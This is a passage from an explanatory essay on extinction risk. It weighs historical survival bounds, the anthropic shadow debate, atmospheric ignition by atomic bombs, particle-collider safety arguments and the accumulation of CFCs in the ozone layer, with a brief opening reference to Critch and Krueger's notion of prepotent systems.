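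Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence does not require a change that great. It requires effects at least as significant as humanity's own, including those of farming and industry, and more people are alive now than before either began. Critch and Krueger could fairly object that people were looking after themselves the whole time. Other species are a better test, because people mostly transformed the Earth without trying to preserve them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) write in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that human activity is dramatically increasing extinction rates, and that our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. Yet most mammal species are still alive. A global change made with little regard for a species can destroy it, but on this evidence it usually has not so far.

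How soon a change becomes fatal depends on whether it keeps going in the same direction. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a condition can shift by 100 steps in either direction before people die. If it moves one step a year, always in the same direction, it reaches the limit after 100 years. If a coin toss decides the direction each year, it takes 10,000 years on average. That is 100 squared, because each random step adds one, on average, to the square of the distance from the start. Ten such conditions moving independently give more chances for one to reach a limit, and the first does so after about 2,400 years on average.

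Correction delays both kinds of movement. If people or natural processes undo half of every step in a steady drift, the condition takes 200 years to reach the limit instead of 100, and if they undo the whole step, it never does. Even a weak pull back toward the starting point greatly delays random movement. If 55 per cent of steps lead back toward the start, instead of 50 per cent, the average time to reach the limit rises from 10,000 years to about 26 billion.

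Technological side effects tend to resemble a steady drift in one direction. A power station adds carbon dioxide to the air every year and never takes any out. Critch and Krueger's phrase about changes compounding over time describes this case well, and by definition people could not correct a prepotent system. This is a better argument for their conclusion than the one about arbitrary planets, but it still needs evidence that the drift would reach the limit of what people can survive. Burning fossil fuel steadily reduces oxygen, for example, but the fuel would run out while nearly all the oxygen was still there.

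### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Critch and Krueger deal only briefly with the objection that humanity has survived for a very long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used that survival to calculate an upper limit on the risk of extinction. They assumed that the chance of extinction in any year is a small constant, μ, because constant risk fits the fossil record of many kinds of organism quite well. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − μ)ᵗ, which is almost exactly exp(−μt) when μ is small.

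Fossils from Ethiopia show that people with modern anatomy lived about 200,000 years ago. A high value of μ would make such long survival a remarkable piece of luck. To find the value at which the chance of surviving this long is only one in ten, set exp(−μt) equal to 0.1 and solve for μ:

μ = ln(10) ÷ t = 2.303 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

This is about 1 in 87,000 a year. A stricter test sets the limit at the annual risk that would make survival a one-in-a-million event. That limit is much higher, and we can be more confident that the true risk is below it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeated the calculation for an older fossil from Morocco and for the whole genus *Homo*.

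| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The one-in-a-million column gives the risks at which our survival so far would have had a one in a million chance. That is not the probability that the true risk is that high, so someone with strong independent reasons to believe in a high risk could still believe in it after taking our survival into account. Few people have such reasons. Even the highest figure in the table, 1 in 14,000 a year, comes to only about 0.7 per cent a century.

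Critch and Krueger reach a similar figure by a cruder method. They use Laplace's law of succession, which says that if something has not happened in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1 ÷ (n + 2). They count the last 10,000 years as 100 trials of a century each, so the chance of natural extinction in the next century comes out at 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. The highest estimate they found for mammals was a median of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below their limits for *Homo sapiens*. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. One estimate put supervolcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which would make our survival hard to explain if most of them could have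 ended humanity. But the largest in the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, does not seem to have come close to doing so. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

These are reasons not to conclude that humanity is fragile just because people can survive only in narrow conditions. People 100,000 years ago needed the same oxygen, water and warmth as people today, and they lived through ice ages and volcanic winters with far less technology. Natural disturbances of that size evidently do not often make conditions unsurvivable everywhere at once. If the danger is now much greater, it must be because technology can disturb the Earth more strongly, faster or in new ways, or because people have become less able to cope.

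The limits apply only to natural risks because the calculation assumes that past risk was at least as high as present risk. No one faced nuclear weapons or synthetic microbes in the Stone Age, so surviving it is no evidence about either. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Putting 81 into the formula in place of 200,000 gives a one-in-ten limit of 1 in 35 a year, which rules out almost no estimate that anyone has proposed. Technologies that nobody has built yet have no record to put into the formula.

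Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human activity probably poses a greater risk of extinction than nature does, though they admit this part is more speculative. Critch and Krueger agree, and use the low natural risk as evidence that if humanity dies out in the next century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. However, the low natural risk shows only which of the two would be the likely cause of extinction, not that the risk from technology is high.

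### Old hazards and modern dependence

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, doubts that the record is so reassuring even for natural hazards. In *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (Baum, 2022), he finds flaws in the argument from deep history and suggests that the natural risk of a global catastrophe may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the objection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out how old hazards could interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. For example, a solar storm strong enough to damage power grids would have done little to foragers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists space weather, pandemics and objects from space among the natural risks that could be large.

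Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for some of this, noting that governments might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. They also show that the historical limit is still somewhat useful in such cases. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must explain how modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous than in the past, or 870 times using the lowest limit in the table.

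Baum's caveat is convincing for catastrophes in general, since billions of people now rely on systems that their ancestors did not have, but it is less convincing for extinction. People today are far more numerous and live in more places than people did 200,000 years ago, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues deliberately left these advantages out when they calculated their limits. To cause extinction, a hazard that starved most city dwellers would also have to kill the farmers, herders and fishers who could feed themselves. GCRI's own summary describes the relative importance of extinction and civilizational collapse as an important uncertainty.

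### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A more basic objection to using the record at all is that everyone who examines it will find that their own species survived, because nobody would be here to examine it if humanity had died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this observation selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of the most destructive events.

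Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some long period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. The catastrophe happens on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. People are therefore still alive on 550 planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have been through the catastrophe. Observers who took that frequency as the true chance would put it at 9 per cent instead of 50, too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor is larger for deadlier events. For events that nobody could survive, they wrote that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

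Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this worry could undermine their limits. They modelled how long a new human species might take to produce "observers", meaning people able to study their own past. If this depends on a single lucky step that could come at any time, the limits hardly change. Even when the step is extremely rare, the 1 in 87,000 figure rises by less than a factor of two and the 1 in 14,000 figure by about a fifth. This is because if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that produced observers would have done so quickly too, and those observers would look back on a much shorter history than ours.

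The limits fail only if observers almost never appear early, for example if they need a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. They point to artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If some communities could develop so much earlier than others, the whole species could presumably have developed earlier too.

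Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that there was no bias to correct. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth where volcanic eruptions sometimes threaten all life, and Jill, who watches safely from Mars. Only Jill could have seen life on Earth end, but both know how many eruptions there have been and that life survived them. Jill can obviously treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas sees no relevant difference between her evidence and Jack's, so he thinks Jack can do the same. On his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have lived to see any other.

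He traces the factor of 5.5 to a confusion between two questions. Survivors who already know that the chance of a catastrophe in each period is 50 per cent should expect to find one in only 1 in 11 past periods. But a real investigator knows the frequency and wants to find the chance. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods, one of which had a catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 in 11, the probability of this history is 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ × 0.1, and if it is 1 in 2, the probability is 11 × (1/2)¹¹ × 0.1. The first probability is about 72 times larger. The 10 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe appears in both and cancels out. Survival is already evidence against a higher chance, which would probably have produced more catastrophes, one of which would have killed everybody.

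The same reasoning applies to the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They assumed that observers would appear at some point, and asked what more could be learned from the length of the record. Thomas replies that the appearance of observers is itself evidence of a low risk, because the species had to last long enough to produce them. When he includes all the evidence, he finds that the original limits need no correction.

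Thomas's case seems convincing, but it assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when those chances affect how many people will ever exist. Philosophers disagree about this, because on some views the mere fact that one exists, or that one is this person rather than another, is evidence about how many people there are. Anyone who rejects the assumption can still rely on the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, in which the bias is small unless observers almost never appear early.

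The argument in *Anthropic Shadow* still has defenders. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that the effect may have led people to underestimate several dangers, including runaway global warming. According to the Gaia hypothesis, natural feedbacks keep the climate stable, but a rapid rise in carbon dioxide is a new kind of event that could overwhelm them. This last possibility doesn't depend on a selection effect, because a disturbance that has never happened has no past frequency to be biased. Jill on Mars would know no more about its effects than Jack. Ćirković and colleagues likewise say that deep history generally reveals little about hazards that people create. Estimating those hazards requires working out what a particular technology could do to the air, the climate, the food supply or the body, and what would stop it.

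## Reactions that could sustain themselves: bombs and particle colliders

A lit match can burn down a forest because each burning twig heats its neighbours enough to set them alight. The energy that does the damage is already in the wood, so the fire's spread depends much more on how many new twigs each burning twig ignites than on the size of the match. If the average is 0.9, one burning twig leads to ten burnt twigs in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10), and the fire goes out. If the average is 1.1, the fire grows by a tenth with every round until it runs out of fuel.

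A reaction like this could make a large buffer useless. The atmosphere holds too much oxygen for ordinary fires to use up, but if the air itself could burn, more air would only mean more fuel. Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the fragility argument would then all be true, because the reaction would reach everywhere, nobody could put it out, and no island or bunker would offer shelter. Physicists have investigated whether nuclear bombs or particle colliders could start such a reaction.

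### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the surrounding air. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they repel each other and fuse readily only when they are hot enough to collide very hard. Air is mostly nitrogen, and Teller worried that the bomb would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would heat the next layer of air enough to fuse as well, and so on around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

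Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, his superior. Compton recalled that they agreed on the need for experiments. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that they felt they had to keep working in the meantime, because German scientists might build a bomb first. This resembles the gamble Bostrom imagined, though nobody had calculated anything like his 1 per cent chance of disaster.

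Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, had meanwhile worked through the problem himself. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found nitrogen fusion "just incredibly unlikely" and had quickly convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire.

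In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of ignition. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, while Nautilus gives it as three in a million, which is nine times higher. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was simply impossible. Because the two accounts differ so much and Bethe rejected both, neither figure is much use as an estimate of what the scientists believed.

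### Energy gained and energy lost

In 1946, a year after Trinity, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a classified Los Alamos report. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to a patch of hot air with how fast the patch would lose it.

Fusing nitrogen nuclei throw out fast fragments, which share their energy with other nuclei by colliding with them. The nuclei pass some of this energy on to electrons, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Because the surrounding air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. If the patch loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the patch cools and the reaction dies out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller expressed the margin as a "safety factor":

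safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The reaction can spread only if this falls below 1. They deliberately exaggerated the danger because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In their more pessimistic version, they assumed that any two nuclei that came within touching distance would react. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy as motion, the maximum possible.

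Even on these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). That would be uncomfortably small if bombs could heat the air that much. But Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, because the bomb's casing and other inert parts absorb so much of the heat. The safety factor was therefore lowest in air about 100,000 times hotter than bombs of the time could make it.

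Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to such a temperature. X-rays leaving a region that large would also collide with hot electrons and carry off even more energy, which would stop the reaction.

They acknowledged that the air might conceivably burn in some less simple way than they had modelled, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically. They asked for further work because their argument was complicated and lacked experimental support.

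Bethe also argued from ordinary stars. Their centres, which he took to be at 20 million degrees, are much hotter than the air around a bomb and contain the same elements. Yet the carbon in the Sun would take several million years to react with hydrogen, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small patch of hot air or water loses its heat almost immediately. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, since estimates of temperatures inside stars depend on theory.

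Physicists made the missing measurement in the early 1950s, when plans for much larger hydrogen bombs had revived the worry. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report assumed.

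Bethe insisted that the question was "absolutely clear" before Trinity, but Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could call ignition impossible without data on the reaction. Bethe was right about the physics and had good reasons. But in 1945 the safety of everyone on Earth depended on a theory that nobody had checked for that reaction.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the oceans contain. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, released 50 megatons.

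### The lithium in Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. They had counted on one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and so more fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

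Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite the test as a failure by experts in a hard science who knew how much was at stake. They had overlooked a reaction, and the same kind of mistake could have made the ignition calculation wrong. Bravo's yield was between two and four times the prediction, and an error that large in the rate of nitrogen fusion would more than cancel a safety factor of 1.6. At the temperatures bombs produce in air, however, nitrogen fusion fell so much further short of sustaining itself that an error of this size would have made no difference. The extra reaction in Bravo could also consume only the lithium inside the bomb. The test is therefore a good reason to distrust experts' confidence in general, but it does not suggest that the atmosphere nearly caught fire.

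### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

Particle colliders accelerate beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together, which concentrates a lot of energy in a tiny space. Most of the safety debate has been about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva.

According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), the strangelet controversy started with an attempt to reassure people. In 1999, shortly before RHIC was due to start up, a magazine printed a letter asking whether the collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it could produce strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about safety soon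 spread through the press.

Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positively charged, and could turn them into more strange matter. It would grow and attract nuclei ever faster until it had converted the whole Earth. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm, and one that decayed quickly would vanish before it could grow.

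Several unlikely things would therefore all have to be true. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives one assessment of each. It calls the existence of strangelets "conceivable", but considers it "unlikely" that they form reasonably stable lumps. It says that theory "strongly favours" a positive charge, and that it is "exceedingly unlikely" that RHIC could make small strangelets at all.

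A collider might also make a microscopic black hole. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, such a hole would evaporate almost at once. If the theory were wrong, the hole might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

Vacuum decay would be worse still. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might push a tiny region into a lower one. That region would expand at the speed of light and convert the universe into a state apparently hostile to any kind of life.

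Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine these possibilities. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the scenarios were "firmly excluded by compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" and that there was no reason to delay the collider.

### What cosmic rays have already tested

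Much of this confidence comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of these collisions are far more energetic than any a collider can produce. If they could start a runaway reaction, the Moon and the visible stars should already have been destroyed. Martin Rees, who later warned of technical misadventure, and Piet Hut first used this argument in 1983 to address the fear that colliders could trigger vacuum decay.

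The comparison with cosmic rays is weaker for strangelets. Any strangelet created when a cosmic ray strikes the Moon would keep moving at enormous speed and might pass through without reacting. One created by two beams meeting head-on in a collider could be slow, which would give it much more time to interact with the matter around it.

Dar, De Rújula and colleagues (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed this gap by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. As Ord and colleagues summarize the argument, the galaxy's magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. A dangerous strangelet would make its star explode, so the number of observed supernovae limits how often this can happen. Dar and colleagues put the risk at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 500 million, per year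 of RHIC operation.

That number looks negligible until it is set against the number of people at risk. About six billion people were alive at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁹ × 6 × 10⁹ = 12 expected deaths a year, or 120 over ten years

This is an upper limit, and the true figure could be zero. But a laboratory expected to kill 120 bystanders would presumably not get permission to open, so a bound of this size cannot show that the risk is acceptable without some further reason to think the risk is far lower.

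The bound also rests on assumptions. Dar and colleagues admitted that a sufficiently contrived hypothesis could always defeat it. For example, if strangelets were stable only up to the mass of the Earth, every star might contain a strange core that heavy, and astronomers would find it hard to detect. Dar and colleagues judged this extremely improbable and called RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

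Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described other loopholes in the empirical evidence. They did not affect the theoretical case against negatively charged strangelets, or against RHIC producing them. But a later version of the Brookhaven review was much more cautious than "firmly excluded". As Kent pointed out, it conceded that strangelets with particular unfortunate properties would invalidate every empirical bound. The reviewers also declined to say how much risk would be acceptable.

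In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom raised the problem of observation selection effects, since nobody could survive to report that vacuum decay had reached their planet. They reasoned that if such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before there had been much time for a disaster, but the Earth formed rather late. Combining this with the Brookhaven analysis, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

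Ord and colleagues call the omission of this bias a demonstrated flaw, and note that RHIC had by then run for five years on the faulty argument. If Thomas is right that survival needs no such correction, the original argument was sound on this point. Either way, the corrected risk figure was much lower than the earlier one.

### White dwarfs and the LHC

By the time CERN was ready to start the LHC, black holes had become the main worry. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Wilczek had dismissed that worry using theoretical assumptions that advances in string theory later undermined. Some physicists had also proposed using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate, so it was awkward to assume that they do.

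In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that black holes should decay quickly according to several physical theories. They argued that if black holes did not decay, those created by cosmic rays would usually carry an electric charge, so ordinary matter would slow and trap them. The Earth's survival would then already show that they were harmless. Collider-made black holes could be a special danger only if black holes were stable and also quickly lost their charge, a combination that known physics makes unlikely.

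They then supposed that black holes were both stable and neutral. How quickly such a hole would grow depends on whether space has extra dimensions and at what distances those dimensions affect gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. If the hole could grow faster, black holes created by cosmic rays should already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to capture even a fast-moving black hole. But astronomers can see such stars far older than this would allow.

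CERN's safety assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), drew on the same reasoning and found no basis for concern. It treated RHIC data as further evidence against strangelet production at the LHC.

### How a small chance of error swamps a tiny risk

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. An obvious reply is that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be much larger than that.

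Ord and colleagues put the reply into a formula. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The probability that people need must also allow for the possibility that it is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that it has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that disaster would still have only a one in a thousand chance of happening if it did. The terms are then:

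10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ + 1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. With the same two assumptions about flaws, other calculated risks change as follows:

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
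| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

So the correction hardly affects ordinary risks, but below about one in a million, the exact size of the calculated probability stops mattering. Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ is no more reassuring than one in a billion. Allowing for error could in principle lower an estimate too, but an estimate already close to zero can hardly fall further.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error. The strangelet bound took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being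 wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

An argument can also fail in ways that rechecking its arithmetic would not expose. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because physicists left out a reaction even though they understood the relevant theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock.

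Ord and colleagues applied this to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and 6.5 billion people were then alive, the acceptable risk of a disaster that killed everyone would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without further argument, and wanted more work done before anyone treated the safety report as final.

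Their reasoning is weakest on the chance of disaster given a flaw, and they admit that nobody has a good estimate of it. Kent later found mistakes in how different versions of the strangelet paper stated the risk, but such mistakes do not make strangelets more likely to exist. Even if the LHC safety report contained an error, a disaster would still require black holes that form at the collider's energies, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow fast. These requirements seem to justify a figure well below 0.15 per cent, but not one nearly as low as 10⁻⁴⁰.

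Using separate arguments also reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a million cases. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 1,000. Giddings and Mangano's case is strong in this respect because the theory of black hole decay and the observed ages of white dwarfs are very different kinds of evidence. The ignition case improved in the same way when measurements at Oak Ridge supported a calculation that had previously relied on theory. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a team of devil's advocates challenge the team that judges the risk.

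Some critics objected that the formula would make even dropping a pencil look dangerous, since nobody can show with complete certainty that it will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that where no plausible mechanism exists, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong, the one in a billion risk would rise about a hundredfold, to one in ten million.

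### Why such reactions are hard to start

Ignition of the air, a growing strangelet or a bubble of new vacuum would kill everyone in a single step, an extreme example of Bostrom's type-0 vulnerability. Accidental extinction is therefore conceivable, but there is no evidence that any bomb or collider has come close to causing it. For bombs, both the physics and the measurements strongly indicate that none has.

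These disasters also have little to do with human fragility. Converting the Earth into strange matter would destroy even the machines that Critch and Krueger consider hardier than people, and it would kill people whether they could stand a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C or 60 °C. An argument from the specific needs of human bodies has to rest on less violent changes.

Air, water and rock have also been through billions of years of lightning, asteroid impacts and cosmic rays. Any runaway reaction that such events could easily start would have used up its fuel long ago, so we should expect these reactions to be rare in ordinary matter. To start one, a technology has to produce conditions more extreme than natural ones, or bring together materials that don't occur together naturally. Engineers found this difficult even when they were trying. Bethe recalled that in 1942 he and his colleagues expected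 an atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium easily. They later discovered that this was very hard to do, even though deuterium is a far better fusion fuel than air.

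## By-products that build up before the harm is seen

Gases that leaked from refrigerators and spray cans in the twentieth century thinned the ozone layer over much of the planet. Nobody wanted those gases in the air, and for decades nobody noticed them. This kind of harm depends on how much has built up, so a release that does no damage in one year can become dangerous if it continues for thirty.

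### How a long-lived gas accumulates

The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Suppose people release one of them at a steady rate of E tonnes a year, and that the average molecule lasts τ years in the air. Each year about 1/τ of the stock, S, breaks down. At first there is little gas to break down, so the stock grows. It levels off when losses equal releases:

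S ÷ τ = E, so S = E × τ

Starting from clean air, the stock after t years is:

S(t) = E × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Once releases stop, the remaining stock shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/τ). Rowland's *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995) gave lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. The table applies the model to four gases, each released at an invented rate of 300,000 tonnes a year.

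| Gas | Lifetime | Stock when it levels off | Time to lose nine-tenths of it after releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary short-lived gas | 1 week | 5,800 tonnes | 16 days |
| Methylchloroform, a solvent | 5 years | 1.5 million tonnes | 12 years |
| CFC-11 | 50 years | 15 million tonnes | 115 years |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 31 million tonnes | 235 years |

Suppose the damage from CFC-11 becomes noticeable at 5 million tonnes (also an invented figure). The stock reaches that level after about 20 years. If people argue for ten years and then stop all releases, the stock will be at 6.8 million tonnes and will take another 15 years to fall back to 5 million. If they instead only halve releases in year 30, the stock will keep growing toward 7.5 million tonnes, because losses are still smaller than releases. To hold it steady, they would have to cut releases by 55 per cent.

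The real gases behaved much like this when governments began to restrict them. Rowland reported that the amount of methylchloroform in the air peaked in 1992 and soon fell sharply, but that by 1995 CFC-11 had only levelled off and CFC-12 was still rising.

### A refrigerant that was safe to handle

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs were neither poisonous in ordinary use nor flammable. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed them for General Motors, demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling a lungful of one and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later put CFCs into air conditioners, foams and spray cans.

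CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe to handle but also makes them last a long time in the air. Most gases released at ground level soon disappear. Sunlight breaks some apart, rain washes out others, and reactive molecules in the air oxidize nearly all the rest, but none of these processes removes CFCs.

In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock took air samples on a voyage from England to Antarctica, using a very sensitive detector he had invented. He found CFC-11 in every sample, and the total in the atmosphere was roughly equal to all that industry had ever made. He and his colleagues published the measurements in 1973 and wrote that these compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

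Rowland wanted to know what would eventually happen to the gas. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his research group, worked on the question in 1973, though neither had much experience with the chemistry of the atmosphere. They concluded that CFC molecules drift about until some of them rise above most of the ozone, to 25 or 30 kilometres. There, harsh ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

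Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule (O₃). The second uses up a free oxygen atom that could have formed a new ozone molecule, and releases the chlorine to start again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before other reactions remove it. Molina and Rowland published their warning in *Nature* in 1974, when the world was releasing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

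The ozone layer has only a small buffer. Ozone makes up about 3 in every 10 million molecules of air, or roughly 2.5 billion tonnes, while the atmosphere holds almost half a million times as much ordinary oxygen. A tonne of CFC-11 contains enough chlorine to destroy about 100,000 tonnes of ozone, so a million tonnes could eventually destroy 40 times as much ozone as exists at any moment. The layer survives because sunlight constantly makes more ozone, and chlorine thins it by shifting the balance between production and loss. A chlorine atom never makes another chlorine atom, so the damage is limited by how much gas people release.

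### The hole over Antarctica

In 1975 two research teams used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere and found CFC-11 at almost exactly the concentrations Rowland and Molina had calculated. By the end of the decade the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted CFCs in spray cans, but other uses continued.

In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring, a finding Rowland called the greatest surprise in the whole story. The October average there had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. (At sea-level pressure, 300 units of pure ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.)

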